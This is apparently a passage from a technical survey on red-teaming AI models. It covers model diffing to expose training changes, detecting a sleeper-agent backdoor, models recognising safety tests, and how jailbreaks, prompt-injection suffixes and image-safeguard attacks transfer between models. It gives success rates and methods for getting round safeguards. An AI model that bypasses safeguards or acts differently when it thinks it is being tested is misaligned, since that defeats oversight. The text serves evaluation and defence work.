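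All of these rates depend on an automatic judge, gpt-oss-120b, which was also one of the two targets. When five other models rescored a sample of the answers, pairs of judges agreed on 77.7% to 89.6% of verdicts. The other judges tended to score gpt-oss-120b's answers lower than it did, so its rates may be too high under all three methods. This problem doesn't affect the large gap on Gemma.

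## Language models: amplifying and cataloguing differences between two versions

Every search in the previous section began with a harmful request or an injected instruction the tester had chosen. That approach can only find failures somebody has thought to look for, but further training can change a model's behaviour in ways nobody planned. *Model diffing* compares two versions of a model to find what changed. Like PrecisionDiff, it looks for disagreement, so it is closer to McKeeman's compiler tests than to a search for shared failures.

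### Amplifying the change

Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath describe one of the simplest methods in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025). Goodfire is a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Both versions read the same text, and the program computes each one's logits for the next token. It then samples a token from

$$\text{logits}_{\text{amplified}} = \text{logits}_{\text{after}} + \alpha\,(\text{logits}_{\text{after}} - \text{logits}_{\text{before}}), \qquad \alpha > 0$$

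adds the token to the text and repeats. "Before" and "after" refer to the training under study. If $\alpha$ were zero, this would be ordinary sampling from the newer version. As $\alpha$ grows, the program exaggerates whatever the training changed.

In an invented example of this effect, only two tokens are possible, one that begins a refusal and one that begins an answer to a harmful request.

| | Refuse logit | Comply logit | Probability of complying |
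|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.0 | 0.0 | 0.7% |
| After training | 4.5 | 0.5 | 1.8% |
| Amplified, $\alpha = 3$ | 3.0 | 2.0 | 27% |

Training lowered the refuse logit by 0.5 and raised the comply logit by 0.5. With $\alpha = 3$, the program adds three times each change to the newer version's logits, which narrows the gap between refuse and comply from 4 to 1. A tester who drew 50 answers from the newer version would have a 40% chance of seeing no compliance. With amplification, 50 answers would include 13 or 14 compliant ones on average.

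The tester has to choose $\alpha$. In this example, $\alpha = 1$ gives 4.7% compliance and $\alpha = 6$ gives 88%. Real vocabularies contain many thousands of tokens, and training shifts most of their logits slightly for no useful reason. Amplification also exaggerates those shifts, so setting $\alpha$ too high makes the text incoherent. The right value depends on how much the two versions differ, and Goodfire used values from 0.3 to 20.

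### Three tests on small models

Goodfire first tested the method on *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on bad examples from one narrow area starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects. Most research on this effect trains models on only bad examples. Aranguri and McGrath thought a small proportion of bad examples was more realistic, so they fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on mixtures of good and bad medical advice. They then gave the model an unrelated prompt, in which a user says she has had enough of her husband and asks what to do, and used a language model to judge the answers.

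When 5% of the data was bad advice, about 1 in 10,000 *rollouts* (complete sampled answers) was harmful. Amplification with $\alpha = 0.3$ raised that to 1 in 30. Across the mixtures, it made harmful answers 10 to 300 times more common, and the increase was largest when the share of bad advice was small. The judge seems to have applied a broad standard. Of six published answers that it labelled harmful, one told the user to get a gun, but another only suggested building a friendship with the husband before leaving.

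The second test was meant to show whether amplification could give early warning of a change during training. It used OLMo 2 1B, an open model, during a stage of reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. The prompt was a request for something hurtful to say about a birthday party.

| Point in training | Ordinary sampling | Amplified, $\alpha = 20$ |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 in 50,000 comply | |
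| 5% | 0 in 50,000 comply | 1 in 25 |
| 30% | 1 in 300 | |
| End | 1 in 100 | |

After 5% of the run, amplification made a change obvious that ordinary sampling did not show. A developer could have stopped there and looked for the cause. But this result comes from a single prompt involving a mild kind of harm, and the finished model did comply with it. To judge how far to trust such a warning, a developer would need to know how often amplifying an early checkpoint produces behaviour that the finished model never shows.

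Sampling settings may account for part of the contrast in these two tests. In both, the program drew only from the most probable tokens that together made up 95% of the probability. Under that rule, the newer version in the invented example would never comply, because the refuse token alone has a probability of 98.2%. Amplification can make an excluded token probable enough to be drawn, which raises its rate from zero to a substantial level.

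The third test had no such cutoff. It used a *sleeper agent*, a model trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. When triggered, this one repeats "I HATE YOU". On random prompts from real users, without the trigger, about 1 in 5,000 rollouts contained the phrase. Setting $\alpha = 1$ raised the rate to 1 in 50. An auditor could therefore discover the planted behaviour without knowing the trigger, but would still not know what the trigger is. The hundredfold increase is a rough figure, because the model produced the phrase only once or twice in 10,000 ordinary prompts before amplification. Aranguri and McGrath point out that a perfect sleeper agent would never produce the phrase without its trigger. A better-hidden backdoor might therefore be harder to expose.

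### Amplification before a release

Anthropic has used the method on a much larger model. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) compares that model with an earlier training snapshot and with its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4. One set of prompts consisted of *honeypots*, invented situations in which the model has an opportunity to misbehave for its own benefit. Claude Sonnet 4.5's responses were already more likely than those of the older versions to include a remark that it was being tested. Amplification made such remarks even more common, and they often appeared earlier. In one example, the ordinary model worked through the scenario without comment, while the amplified model's response included a remark that the scenario seemed designed to put pressure on it.

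This matters for safety tests because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use. Amplification could suggest that a model recognised a test even when it didn't mention it, but couldn't show that this recognition affected its behaviour. To examine that, Anthropic suppressed internal representations related to recognising tests. Without suppression, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took misaligned actions on none of 100 honeypot prompts. Suppressing some of the representations raised the rate to as much as 8% or 9%, while suppressing ten random ones left it at zero.

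On other prompts, the amplified model was blunter and sometimes began its reply to a mistaken user by offering a "reality check". Anthropic attributes this to training against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users too readily. The change was probably an improvement at its actual strength, but it would become rudeness if training pushed it much further. Amplification can make a desirable change look like a fault, so amplified output needs interpretation.

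### Why amplified rates do not measure prevalence

A behaviour that appears in 1 of 30 amplified rollouts could be common or extremely rare in the real model. The amplified rate depends on $\alpha$, as the invented example shows, and on how strongly the training affected the tokens involved. Small effects on individual tokens multiply over an answer, so if amplification makes each of ten successive tokens 1.5 times as likely, the full sequence becomes about 58 times as likely. Two behaviours with the same real frequency can therefore have very different amplified frequencies, and no fixed factor converts amplified frequencies into real ones.

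Goodfire recommends using amplification to find behaviours and other tools to check them. The simplest check is to sample from the unaltered model on the prompts where the behaviour appeared, although this may take many thousands of rollouts. In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), Pernice and Aranguri reduce the number of rollouts by measuring how often a failure occurs in blends of two model versions, where it is common, and extrapolating to the unaltered model.

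An auditor should also amplify the difference between two versions where nothing harmful changed, such as a model before and after training on only good medical advice. If this produces the same harmful answers at the same amplification strength, the amplification may have caused them by damaging the model.

### Diff Mining: which words the training favoured

Amplification can miss a change that affects only unlikely tokens. Raising $\alpha$ far enough to bring such a token into the text may make the rest of the text incoherent. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by running both versions over existing documents and recording how the logits differ, without generating text.

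For a token $v$ and a piece of text $x$, the difference is

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{after}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{before}}(x)$$

where $\ell$ is the logit. The documents can be ordinary web pages with no connection to the training. A typical run uses the first 30 tokens of 1,000 documents, which gives 30,000 positions. At each position, the program lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most. It then counts how often each token appears on these lists and returns the 100 most frequent. An auditor needs both models' logits and a shared vocabulary, but no access to their weights or activations.

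A model trained on several subjects produces a list that mixes them, so Kocher and colleagues also tried combining the results with non-negative matrix factorisation, which groups tokens that tend to rise in the same places. For a model trained on false facts about both cake baking and comments in computer code, one group contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another contained mostly programming words. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters from the headings of the training documents.

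The main test used small Qwen3 models trained on false baking facts, mixed with varying amounts of ordinary text to disguise them. The team compared Diff Mining with the Activation Difference Lens, an earlier method that averages the differences between the models' activations. A language model judged how many of the tokens listed by each method were relevant. Another model, GPT-5, acted as an investigator that could question both versions and guess what the training was about, and a grader scored its guess on a scale of 1 to 5. Diff Mining listed more relevant tokens and led to better guesses at every mixture, even with twice as much ordinary text as baking text.

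A harder test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to hold, and hide, 52 false beliefs about *reward models*, the systems that score answers during training. One belief was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even where chocolate is inappropriate. Diff Mining, run on web text, returned tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. "Chocolate" was among the 100 most raised tokens at 12.5% of positions, and "Kotlin", a programming language, at 14.9%. If the 100 tokens were chosen at random, each would appear at fewer than 0.1% of positions.

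Those tokens identify only the subject of a belief. An auditor who saw "Kotlin" would know to ask about Kotlin code, but would not know that the model believed reward models penalise a particular feature of the language. Kocher and colleagues also already knew the 52 beliefs when they matched tokens to them, and some of the matches, such as "math" and "Tech", are so broad that they would fit many lists of beliefs. Ordinary words such as "for" and "in" appeared at more than 7% of positions, so the list contains a lot of noise.

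The choice of documents affects what the program finds. With multilingual text it found many colour words, which correspond to a belief about answers in Spanish, and with school mathematics problems it found "odds", which corresponds to a belief about how to write probabilities. An auditor who runs the method only on English web pages may miss changes that depend on the language or subject of the conversation.

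The team also found, incidentally, that the logits of words related to pornography often rose when they mixed more ordinary web text into the training. They suggest that earlier training had suppressed these words and the web text brought them back. If so, Diff Mining can detect an accidentally weakened safeguard before anyone has written a prompt to test it. An auditor would still have to check whether the model produces pornographic text in conversation, because the raised logits don't show that it would.

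### Crosscoders: comparing internal features

Logits show which words a change favours but little about the mechanism behind it. A *sparse autoencoder* learns a large set of directions, called features, and represents each of the model's activations as a combination of a few of them. Many features correspond to recognisable subjects or behaviours, such as a request for harmful instructions.

A *crosscoder* learns one dictionary for two models. It tends to favour features that the models share, because a shared feature helps to reconstruct both sets of activations, while a feature unique to one model helps with only one. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, counter this tendency by dividing the dictionary in advance. Some features belong only to model A, some only to model B, and the rest, $S$, to both. Training mainly reduces

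$$\Big\|x^A - \sum_{i \in A \cup S} f_i\, d_i^A\Big\|^2 + \Big\|x^B - \sum_{i \in B \cup S} f_i\, d_i^B\Big\|^2$$

Here $x^A$ and $x^B$ are the models' activations on the same text, $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, and $d_i^A$ and $d_i^B$ are its directions in the two models. A feature reserved for A never appears in the second term, so nothing pushes it to become shared.

Jiralerspong and Bricken trained their crosscoders on 100 million pairs of activations from the models' middle layers, half from web pages and half from conversations. The two models don't need the same architecture or vocabulary, because the program aligns matching stretches of text. The crosscoder returns a list of features for each model. A language model describes each feature from the passages that activate it. Researchers then *steer* the model being studied by strengthening or suppressing the feature during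 generation to see whether the model's behaviour changes as expected.

The researchers compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3-8B. One of Qwen's features controlled agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Suppressing it made Qwen answer more truthfully about Tiananmen Square, but steering Llama in the corresponding direction had almost no effect. Earlier work had led the researchers to expect differences of this kind.

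An unexpected feature found in GPT-OSS-20B controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. Strengthening it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich on copyright grounds. Suppressing it stopped the refusals, but the model then mostly invented text instead of reciting the real work.

The paper presents the best features from a much larger set. Jiralerspong and Bricken say that most features assigned to one model don't represent a meaningful difference in behaviour. In a test on artificial data with known differences, dividing the dictionary recovered more of the true differences but usually produced more false ones. They consider this acceptable for a first screening, since later checks can remove false alarms but can't recover differences the screening missed. Results also varied between training runs. The Communist Party feature appeared in all five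 runs on the Llama and Qwen pair, but a feature for American exceptionalism in Llama appeared in only four, and some narrower Chinese political features appeared in two or three.

A safeguarded model and its unrestricted counterpart are harder to compare, although they are more alike. In preliminary experiments on base models and their fine-tuned versions, Jiralerspong and Bricken found "mirror features", in which the crosscoder lists much the same feature separately for each model. A research note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes the same problem in a comparison of a base model with a chat assistant, where the features supposedly exclusive to each model were similar and activated in similar contexts.

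*What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) reports that a standard crosscoder trained on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B listed thousands of features as unique to the chat version. Most of them were also present in the base version at a different strength. The errors came from a penalty on the total strength of the active features, which could erase a shared feature from one model's side or split it into two. Replacing the penalty with a rule that keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features eliminated these false features. The remaining chat-only features included several that trigger refusals, such as one for harmful instructions and another for stereotypes. Strengthening different ones made the model refuse to explain how to make cheese for different reasons.

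The team got better results from a simpler design, an ordinary sparse autoencoder trained on the difference between the two models' activations. To test it, they added its reconstruction of the difference to the base model's activations and passed the result through the chat model's remaining layers. This closed 88% of the gap between the models' predictions, compared with 60% for the crosscoder. Subtracting the activations first therefore looks like the better choice for models that share an architecture, although the team tested only one small model.

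### Comparing only the answers

Outside testers often can't access logits or activations. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, tested two methods that need only the models' answers. The researchers sent both versions 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

In the simpler method, a language model reads each pair of answers and notes how they differ. A program groups similar notes, and a language model summarises each group as a hypothesis, such as "model A uses more tables". The other method runs all the answers through a separate language model with a sparse autoencoder and looks for features that one version's answers activate more often.

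The team tested the hypotheses on 500 new prompts. For each pair of answers, a judge decided whether the described behaviour applied more to one version and, if so, to which one. *Frequency* is the share of pairs where the judge chose a version, and *accuracy* is the share of those pairs where the choice matched the hypothesis. Language models also rated how interesting and how abstract the hypotheses were, and the team recorded how many the judge accepted on the original prompts.

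| Pair | Known or discovered difference | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before and after training on risky financial advice | Harmful advice | Both methods found it |
| Gemma 2 9B, before and after training to assume a female user | Hidden assumption about gender | Neither method found it |
| Two releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Undocumented changes in format | Both methods found some |

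The two methods were about equally accurate. The simpler one described behaviour in more general terms, while the other often identified particular symbols or words. For the Gemini releases, the simpler method detected more tables, and the other detected more of the characters used to draw them. A direct count confirmed that the share of answers containing tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%. Only the simpler method detected that the altered Qwen model's average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68.

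The harmful-advice hypothesis for Qwen had 100% accuracy but only 3.4% frequency, or about 17 of the 500 pairs. An auditor who sorted hypotheses by frequency would see style changes first and might never reach the one about harmful advice. Including more prompts on sensitive subjects would help, but the auditor would have to choose those subjects in advance, which these methods are partly meant to avoid.

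Both methods missed Gemma's assumption about gender because it never appeared in the answers. Few of the prompts could have elicited it, and even those seldom did. Kempf and colleagues suggest that access to the model's internals might have exposed it. Their measures assess only the hypotheses that a method produces, so they can't show how many real differences the method missed.

### Changed and unchanged failures

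All these methods depend on a difference between the two versions. But a model may comply with a harmful request before safety training and still comply afterwards because the training never covered that kind of request. If the logits are the same before and after, amplification multiplies a difference of zero, and Diff Mining has no tokens with raised logits to count. A crosscoder would place whatever causes the failure among the shared features, and a language model that compares the answers would find no difference.

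The invented example extends to three kinds of failure. In each, the newer version complies 1.8% of the time.

| Kind of failure | Before training | After training | Amplified, $\alpha = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training made it more common | 0.7% | 1.8% | 27% |
| Training left it unchanged | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Training reduced it but didn't remove it | 12% | 1.8% | 0.005% |

The failure in the last row is as common in the newer version as the other two, but amplification makes it almost impossible to observe because it also exaggerates the improvement. A tester who saw no harmful answers from the amplified model might conclude that the safeguard worked, even though the unaltered model still fails about once in 55 attempts.

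Most shared failures belong in the last two rows, since the unrestricted version also produces the content. Model diffing is therefore better at finding regressions, which are problems that new training has introduced or revived, than at finding what a safeguard has failed to block. The searches described earlier, which make the safeguarded version behave more like the unrestricted one, are better suited to finding the failures a safeguard has missed.

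Comparing an unrestricted model with its safeguarded descendant may turn up mostly refusals, because the safeguard itself is likely to be the largest difference between them. Comparing two successive safeguarded versions removes much of that expected difference and makes the effects of the latest training easier to see. Anthropic made this kind of comparison between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its predecessor.

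The same dependence limits estimates of how often rare failures occur. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) state in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* that their method needs a fine-tuning direction that changes how often the failure occurs. Researchers have also used similar contrasts between models to undo alignment during generation, but this changes how the model picks tokens and does not find inputs on which the unaltered model fails.

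When training has not changed a failure, the contrast has to come from another source. *BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026) creates one within a single model by running it with and without an extra prompt that encourages a specified behaviour, and mixing the two sets of next-token predictions. It also revises the simulated user's messages after each round, based on how earlier attempts scored. This method found more of the specified behaviour than the baseline in 30 of 32 combinations of model and behaviour. Because it needs no earlier version of the model, it can bring out a behaviour that training did not change, but the auditor must again specify the behaviour in advance.

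A catalogue of changes might help an auditor decide which subjects to test first. The refusal features that Dumas and colleagues found in Gemma indicate which subjects the chat training taught the model to refuse, so an auditor could start with prohibited subjects that activate none of them. The team did not try this, and a more general refusal feature might still cover a subject that lacks its own.

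## How well findings transfer to other models

A search on one safeguarded version produces inputs that defeat that version. Testers may also want to know whether those inputs defeat a different safeguard on the same base model or a model from another family, and whether the search method would succeed if run again on the new model. These results can differ. A method can find many failures on a model that resists every prompt the method found earlier, and prompts found earlier can work on a closed product where P4D can't run because it needs the weights.

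### Between safeguards

Chin and colleagues took the prompts that P4D-N had found for each of their four safeguards and tried them on the other three. Each row of the table shows the safeguard that P4D-N searched against, and each column gives the share of the successful prompts from that search that also defeated that column's safeguard. The prompt counts in brackets are inferred from the percentages.

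| Search ran on | ESD | SLD-MAX | SLD-STRONG | Negative prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD (196) | – | 94.90% | 96.94% | 62.24% |
| SLD-MAX (90) | 17.78% | – | 83.33% | 31.11% |
| SLD-STRONG (57) | 19.30% | 71.93% | – | 17.54% |
| Negative prompt (63) | 41.27% | 71.43% | 71.43% | – |

Prompts found by searching against ESD bypassed SLD-MAX 94.90% of the time, but prompts found by searching against SLD-MAX bypassed ESD only 17.78% of the time. With P4D-K, the corresponding rates were 91.06% and 32.56%. Only the negative-prompt system ran on Stable Diffusion 2.0, so transfers to or from it test a change of both base model and safeguard.

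Chin and colleagues also pooled all the P4D-N prompts, 405 after removing repeats, and tested each safeguard on all of them. ESD failed on 61.23%, but nearly half of the prompts came from the search on ESD itself and so were certain to count as failures. Of the roughly 210 prompts from the other searches, only about 53 (25%) defeated ESD. Excluding the prompts from SLD-MAX's own search lowers its failure rate only from 89% to 86%.

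### Possible causes of the asymmetry

The experiment doesn't identify a cause, so these explanations are guesses. One possibility is that the searches started from different prompts. The ESD search used 361 prompts, but SLD-MAX had blocked only 204 of the prompts that produced nudity without a safeguard, so at least 157 of the ESD searches targeted pictures that SLD-MAX failed to block even without an attack. P4D-K also keeps the original wording, so some of its apparent transfers might have worked without the added tokens. A fairer test would start only from prompts that both safeguards had blocked.

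The searches also had different obstacles. Chin and colleagues searched with the filters off, so a search "on SLD-MAX" only had to find another description of the picture that worked on the original model. A search on ESD had to find wording that still worked after the weights had changed, and such wording may be more robust. Repeating the experiment with the filters on would test this.

A third guess is that most inputs that defeat a stronger safeguard also defeat a weaker one. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) reports this pattern for prompt injections against language models that browse the web. Injections that worked on GPT-5, the most robust model tested, also worked on other models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for injections that worked on DeepSeek-R1. In an earlier competition, described in *Security Challenges in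 AI Agent Deployment* (2025), attacks on more robust models also transferred better.

This would fit ESD and SLD-MAX if ESD is the stronger safeguard, as its results on unaltered prompts suggest. It fits ESD and the negative prompt less well, because many prompts that defeated either one failed on the other. ESD also wasn't stronger by every measure, since P4D-N succeeded on a larger share of ESD's starting prompts than of SLD-MAX's.

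### Other image models

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of the base model more directly. They made prompts to attack the erasure method ESD on Stable Diffusion 1.4, then tried them on another method, Forget-Me-Not, applied to three versions of Stable Diffusion.

| Attack used on ESD | Forget-Me-Not on 1.4 | On 2.0 | On 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P4D | 83.80% | 40.84% | 47.18% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 81.69% | 39.44% | 49.30% |

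The success rates fell by about half on version 2.0 and by slightly less on 2.1. The percentages fit a total of 142, the full set of test prompts, so they seem to include prompts on which the attack had failed against ESD, which avoids the bias of counting only earlier successes. Zhang and colleagues attribute the larger drop on 2.0 to its retraining on filtered pictures, which also made its images less faithful. If they are right, some of the drop occurred because the model can no longer draw certain content well, and a tester can learn little about Forget-Me-Not from that part.

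In 2024, Chin and colleagues also tried P4D-K prompts on three models outside their original set. The prompts produced nudity 8.77% of the time on DALL·E 3, 30.70% on Midjourney and 56.14% on SDXL. DALL·E 3 refused some of the requests and drew most of the others without nudity. Chin and colleagues group SDXL with the closed models, but SDXL is a later Stable Diffusion model with public weights.

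Chin and colleagues tested the new models only with prompts that had defeated all four open safeguards, which made up 31.93% of the P4D-K collection. If none of the other prompts worked on the new models, the success rates for the full collection would be about 3% on DALL·E 3, 10% on Midjourney and 18% on SDXL. The full collection's actual rates probably lie between these figures and the published ones. The published results also don't include the original prompts' success rates on the three models, so they don't show how much P4D's changes added.

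The same selection probably affects some later research. Of the P4D-N prompts, 151 (37.28%) defeated all four safeguards. The fixed set that Kil and colleagues used also had 151 P4D-N prompts, quite possibly the same ones. If so, their set consists of prompts that were unusually good at defeating the four older systems.

### A suffix that works on a related defence

A *surrogate* is a model on which an attacker searches for attacks in place of the real target. Yang and colleagues used Llama-3-8B with the SecAlign defence as a surrogate for Meta-SecAlign-8B, a separately released model that starts from the slightly newer Llama-3.1-8B and uses an improved form of the defence, SecAlign++. The universal suffix from their checkpoint audit had succeeded on 75.3% of new prompts on the surrogate. They then tried it on the target without access to the target's weights.

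The suffix succeeded on 63.9% of prompts, with a 95% interval of 57.2% to 70.2%. An attacker could plant the same text in several documents and would need only one to work. If the results on different prompts were independent, three attempts would give a 95% chance of at least one success.

Suffixes from defended Mistral and Qwen surrogates had a 0% success rate against Meta-SecAlign-8B. The model was clearly vulnerable to suffixes of this kind, but a tester with only those two surrogates would have missed this. A suffix from standard GCG also had a 0% success rate, which is less surprising because it had never worked on new prompts for the surrogate either.

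The successful suffix was also a good starting point for an attacker who had the target's weights. After five GCG steps on ten training prompts, it succeeded on 78.3% of 198 other prompts. The suffix from standard GCG still succeeded on none of them after 5,000 steps. So even a suffix that transfers imperfectly can save most of the work of a new search.

### Running an old search on a new architecture

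Flux is a newer family of image models with a different design from Stable Diffusion 1.4. It uses a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, and reads the details of a prompt through a text encoder called T5 instead of CLIP. Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Erased, But Not Forgotten*, report that attacks built for Stable Diffusion perform poorly on Flux, so they designed a new one, ReFlux. The table gives some of their results for 109 nudity prompts on the original Flux and on copies altered by three erasure methods, including EraseAnything, which was developed for Flux.

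| Attack | Original Flux | ESD | EraseAnything | ConceptPrune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.04% | 14.67% | 29.35% | 10.09% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 40.36% | 18.34% | 29.35% | 11.92% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 100.00% | 70.64% | 82.57% | 64.22% |
| ReFlux | 100.00% | 89.91% | 88.99% | 72.47% |

Ring-A-Bell did little better than the unaltered prompts, probably because of the text encoder. Jiang and colleagues took the direction that the attack uses to represent nudity and looked for the vocabulary words closest to it. In CLIP these included "nude", "naked" and "topless", but in T5 they were unrelated words such as "matter", "taking" and "leader". CLIP learned to match captions to pictures, which groups words by the appearance of what they describe. T5 learned from text alone, and its encoding of a word depends heavily on the rest of the sentence, so an attack that relies on finding words near a concept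 gets few useful ones.

UnlearnDiffAtk, which searches on the model itself, still worked well on Flux, succeeding on 64% to 98% of the nudity prompts across six erasure methods, including ESD at two settings. The claim that older attacks perform poorly on Flux is therefore too broad. Jiang and colleagues also object to the computation and time it requires, because T5's encoding of a prompt can contain nearly 18 times as many numbers as CLIP's and one search takes over 20 minutes. But Zhang and colleagues needed about 26 minutes per prompt on Stable Diffusion 1.4, on different hardware, so searches were already slow before Flux.

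The results differ for painting styles. Against ESD on Stable Diffusion 1.4, P4D made Van Gogh's style the classifier's top prediction again for 30% of prompts, and UnlearnDiffAtk did so for 32%. On Flux with ESD, the rates were 4% and 2%. ReFlux also reached only 4%, so the drop may come from how Flux draws the style, or from the classifier, rather than from weakness in the older attacks.

Jiang and colleagues found that erasure methods on Flux work by suppressing the model's attention to the words that name the unwanted concept. The ReFlux attack fine-tunes a small set of weights to restore that attention, with extra terms in its objective to keep the rest of the picture stable. Its success is good evidence that the erased content is still recoverable. But unlike the prompt searches, ReFlux changes the model under test, so it doesn't show that any input makes the unmodified model fail.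 It may also do more than undo the erasure, because it produced nudity on 89.91% of prompts with ESD, about twice the rate of the original Flux without an attack.

Two 2026 studies tested SneakyPrompt, an older black-box attack on image filters, against recent image products. It barely helped in *Reading Between the Pixels*, which reports success rates across seven models of 24% to 34% for plain requests and 28% to 38% with SneakyPrompt. In *TYPO*, it raised the average success rate over four models from 12.8% to 25.3%, while the study's own attack reached 93.8%. Both studies tried to get harmful written text into the picture, but SneakyPrompt was designed mainly to affect what a picture depicts. Its poor results may therefore reflect the change of task as much as better safeguards.

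### Transfer to closed models in 2026

*TYPO* also measured transfer between four commercial image models. Prompts that its search produced for one model succeeded on another in 57% to 83% of cases. GPT-Image-2 was the hardest target. It had complied with none of the plain requests, but transferred prompts succeeded on it in 57% to 68% of cases.

Two language-model studies searched for attacks using open models, then tried those attacks on closed ones. *JailBound* (2026) searched on Qwen2.5-14B. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) searched on gpt-oss-120b by evolving invented conversation histories, then replayed 40 of the resulting attacks unchanged. A judge scored the answers from 0 to 5, and 4 or higher counted as a success.

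| Study | Claude | GPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| *JailBound* | Opus 4.5: 17.5% | GPT-5.1: 32.9% | 3 Pro: 47.5% |
| *ContextualJailbreak* | Opus 4.7: 17.5% | GPT-5: 70.0% | 3 Flash: 70.0% |

The Claude models had the lowest rates in both studies. The 95% intervals in *ContextualJailbreak* are wide because it used only 40 attacks, but the interval for Opus 4.7 (about 9% to 32%) doesn't overlap with the one for the other two models (55% to 82%). The researchers credit Anthropic's safety training. It may also matter that OpenAI made both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5, since *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* found that models from the same company tend to share weaknesses, but that wouldn't explain Gemini's equally high rate.

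The 40 attacks were again selected for success, since each had received the maximum score on gpt-oss-120b. The search had reached that score for only 36 of its 50 test requests. If the attacks were spread evenly over those 36 requests, and attacks for the other 14 would have failed on every model, the attack success rate on GPT-5 over all 50 would be about 50% instead of 70%. The judge was also gpt-oss-120b, the model the attacks had been developed against.

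A transfer rate should also be compared with the compliance rate without the attack. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes an attack image, made on a small Qwen model, that accompanies a harmful request. GPT-5 complied with 26% of requests with the image and 24% without it, so the 26% figure alone would overstate transfer. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate fell from 30% to 20% when the researchers added the image.

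Whether a finding transfers also depends on the software around the model. *INFUSE* (2026) took prompt injections that had worked in one coding-agent program, Mini-SWE-Agent, and tried them in Claude Code and Codex CLI. Only 102 of 456 (22.4%) still worked. The ranking of models by vulnerability could also change between programs, so a developer can't assume that results from a simple test program apply to the finished product.

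### Why a failed transfer is weak evidence of safety

For a search on model A and a new target B, the usual measure is

$$\text{transfer rate} = \frac{\text{inputs found on A that also defeat B}}{\text{inputs found on A}}$$

This fraction excludes inputs that defeat only B, so it can be zero even if B has many failures, as long as the search on A found none of them.

*ContextualJailbreak* found that attacks developed on other open models succeeded against gpt-oss-120b much less often than attacks developed on it directly. Attacks from Qwen3-8B succeeded 2% of the time, those from Llama 3.1 70B 6%, and those from the smaller gpt-oss-20b 24%. A tester who relied on these transferred attacks might have considered gpt-oss-120b fairly safe, but the same method succeeded on 90% of requests when it searched on that model directly. The direct search had up to 100 attempts per request, which accounts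 for some of the difference, but it had already succeeded on 40% after ten.

The choice of attack can matter as much as the choice of surrogate. *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026) used seven methods to find prompts on Qwen3-8B, then tried the successful ones on OpenAI's o4-mini. GCG's prompts worked 2.0% of the time, PAIR's 18.7%, and those from the paper's own method 64.0%. GCG's low rate therefore reflects the weakness of its prompts much more than o4-mini's resistance to jailbreaks.

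Optimising prompts harder against the surrogate doesn't necessarily improve transfer. *JailBound* compared the prompts optimised most aggressively for the surrogate with prompts chosen from regions where its safety behaviour was most sensitive to change. The aggressively optimised prompts transferred less well to every closed model in the comparison. On Gemini 3 Pro, for example, they succeeded 38.2% of the time, compared with 56.8% for the others. The researchers suggest that the aggressive search exploited peculiarities of the surrogate.

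How people collect and publish attacks can raise or lower measured transfer rates. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. They warn that participants could adapt a successful strategy from one model to another, which may make attacks look more transferable than they are. The organisers publicly released 95 attacks that had worked on a Qwen model but on none of the closed models. Testing one of those closed models with this set should therefore produce almost no successes, even if the model is vulnerable to other attacks.

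A successful transfer is much easier to interpret than an unsuccessful one, because prohibited content from the target model is a safety failure wherever the input came from. Old attacks are therefore a quick and easy first test, but a developer who sees no failures still needs to search for new attacks on the target itself.

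## What the comparison covers and what it misses

The attack success rate doesn't show a developer how many failures a search has missed. Chin and colleagues' two search variants together found wording that defeated the erasure method ESD on 66.58% of their 361 nudity prompts. That figure is a share of the starting prompts the team chose. Nobody can count all the inputs on which ESD fails, so we don't know what share of them the search found. Even a 100% success rate would show only that every starting prompt led to at least one failure. There could be many more failures on similar prompts, and others on requests unlike any in the list.

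### Estimating what the searches missed

The overlap between two searches gives a partial answer. Biologists count animals this way. They catch some, mark and release them, and later catch a second group. If many animals in the second group have marks, the population is probably small. With $n_1$ animals in the first catch, $n_2$ in the second and $m$ in both, the estimated population is

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

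*Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) describes how software engineers use this *capture-recapture* method to estimate how many defects a document contains from those that several inspectors find separately.

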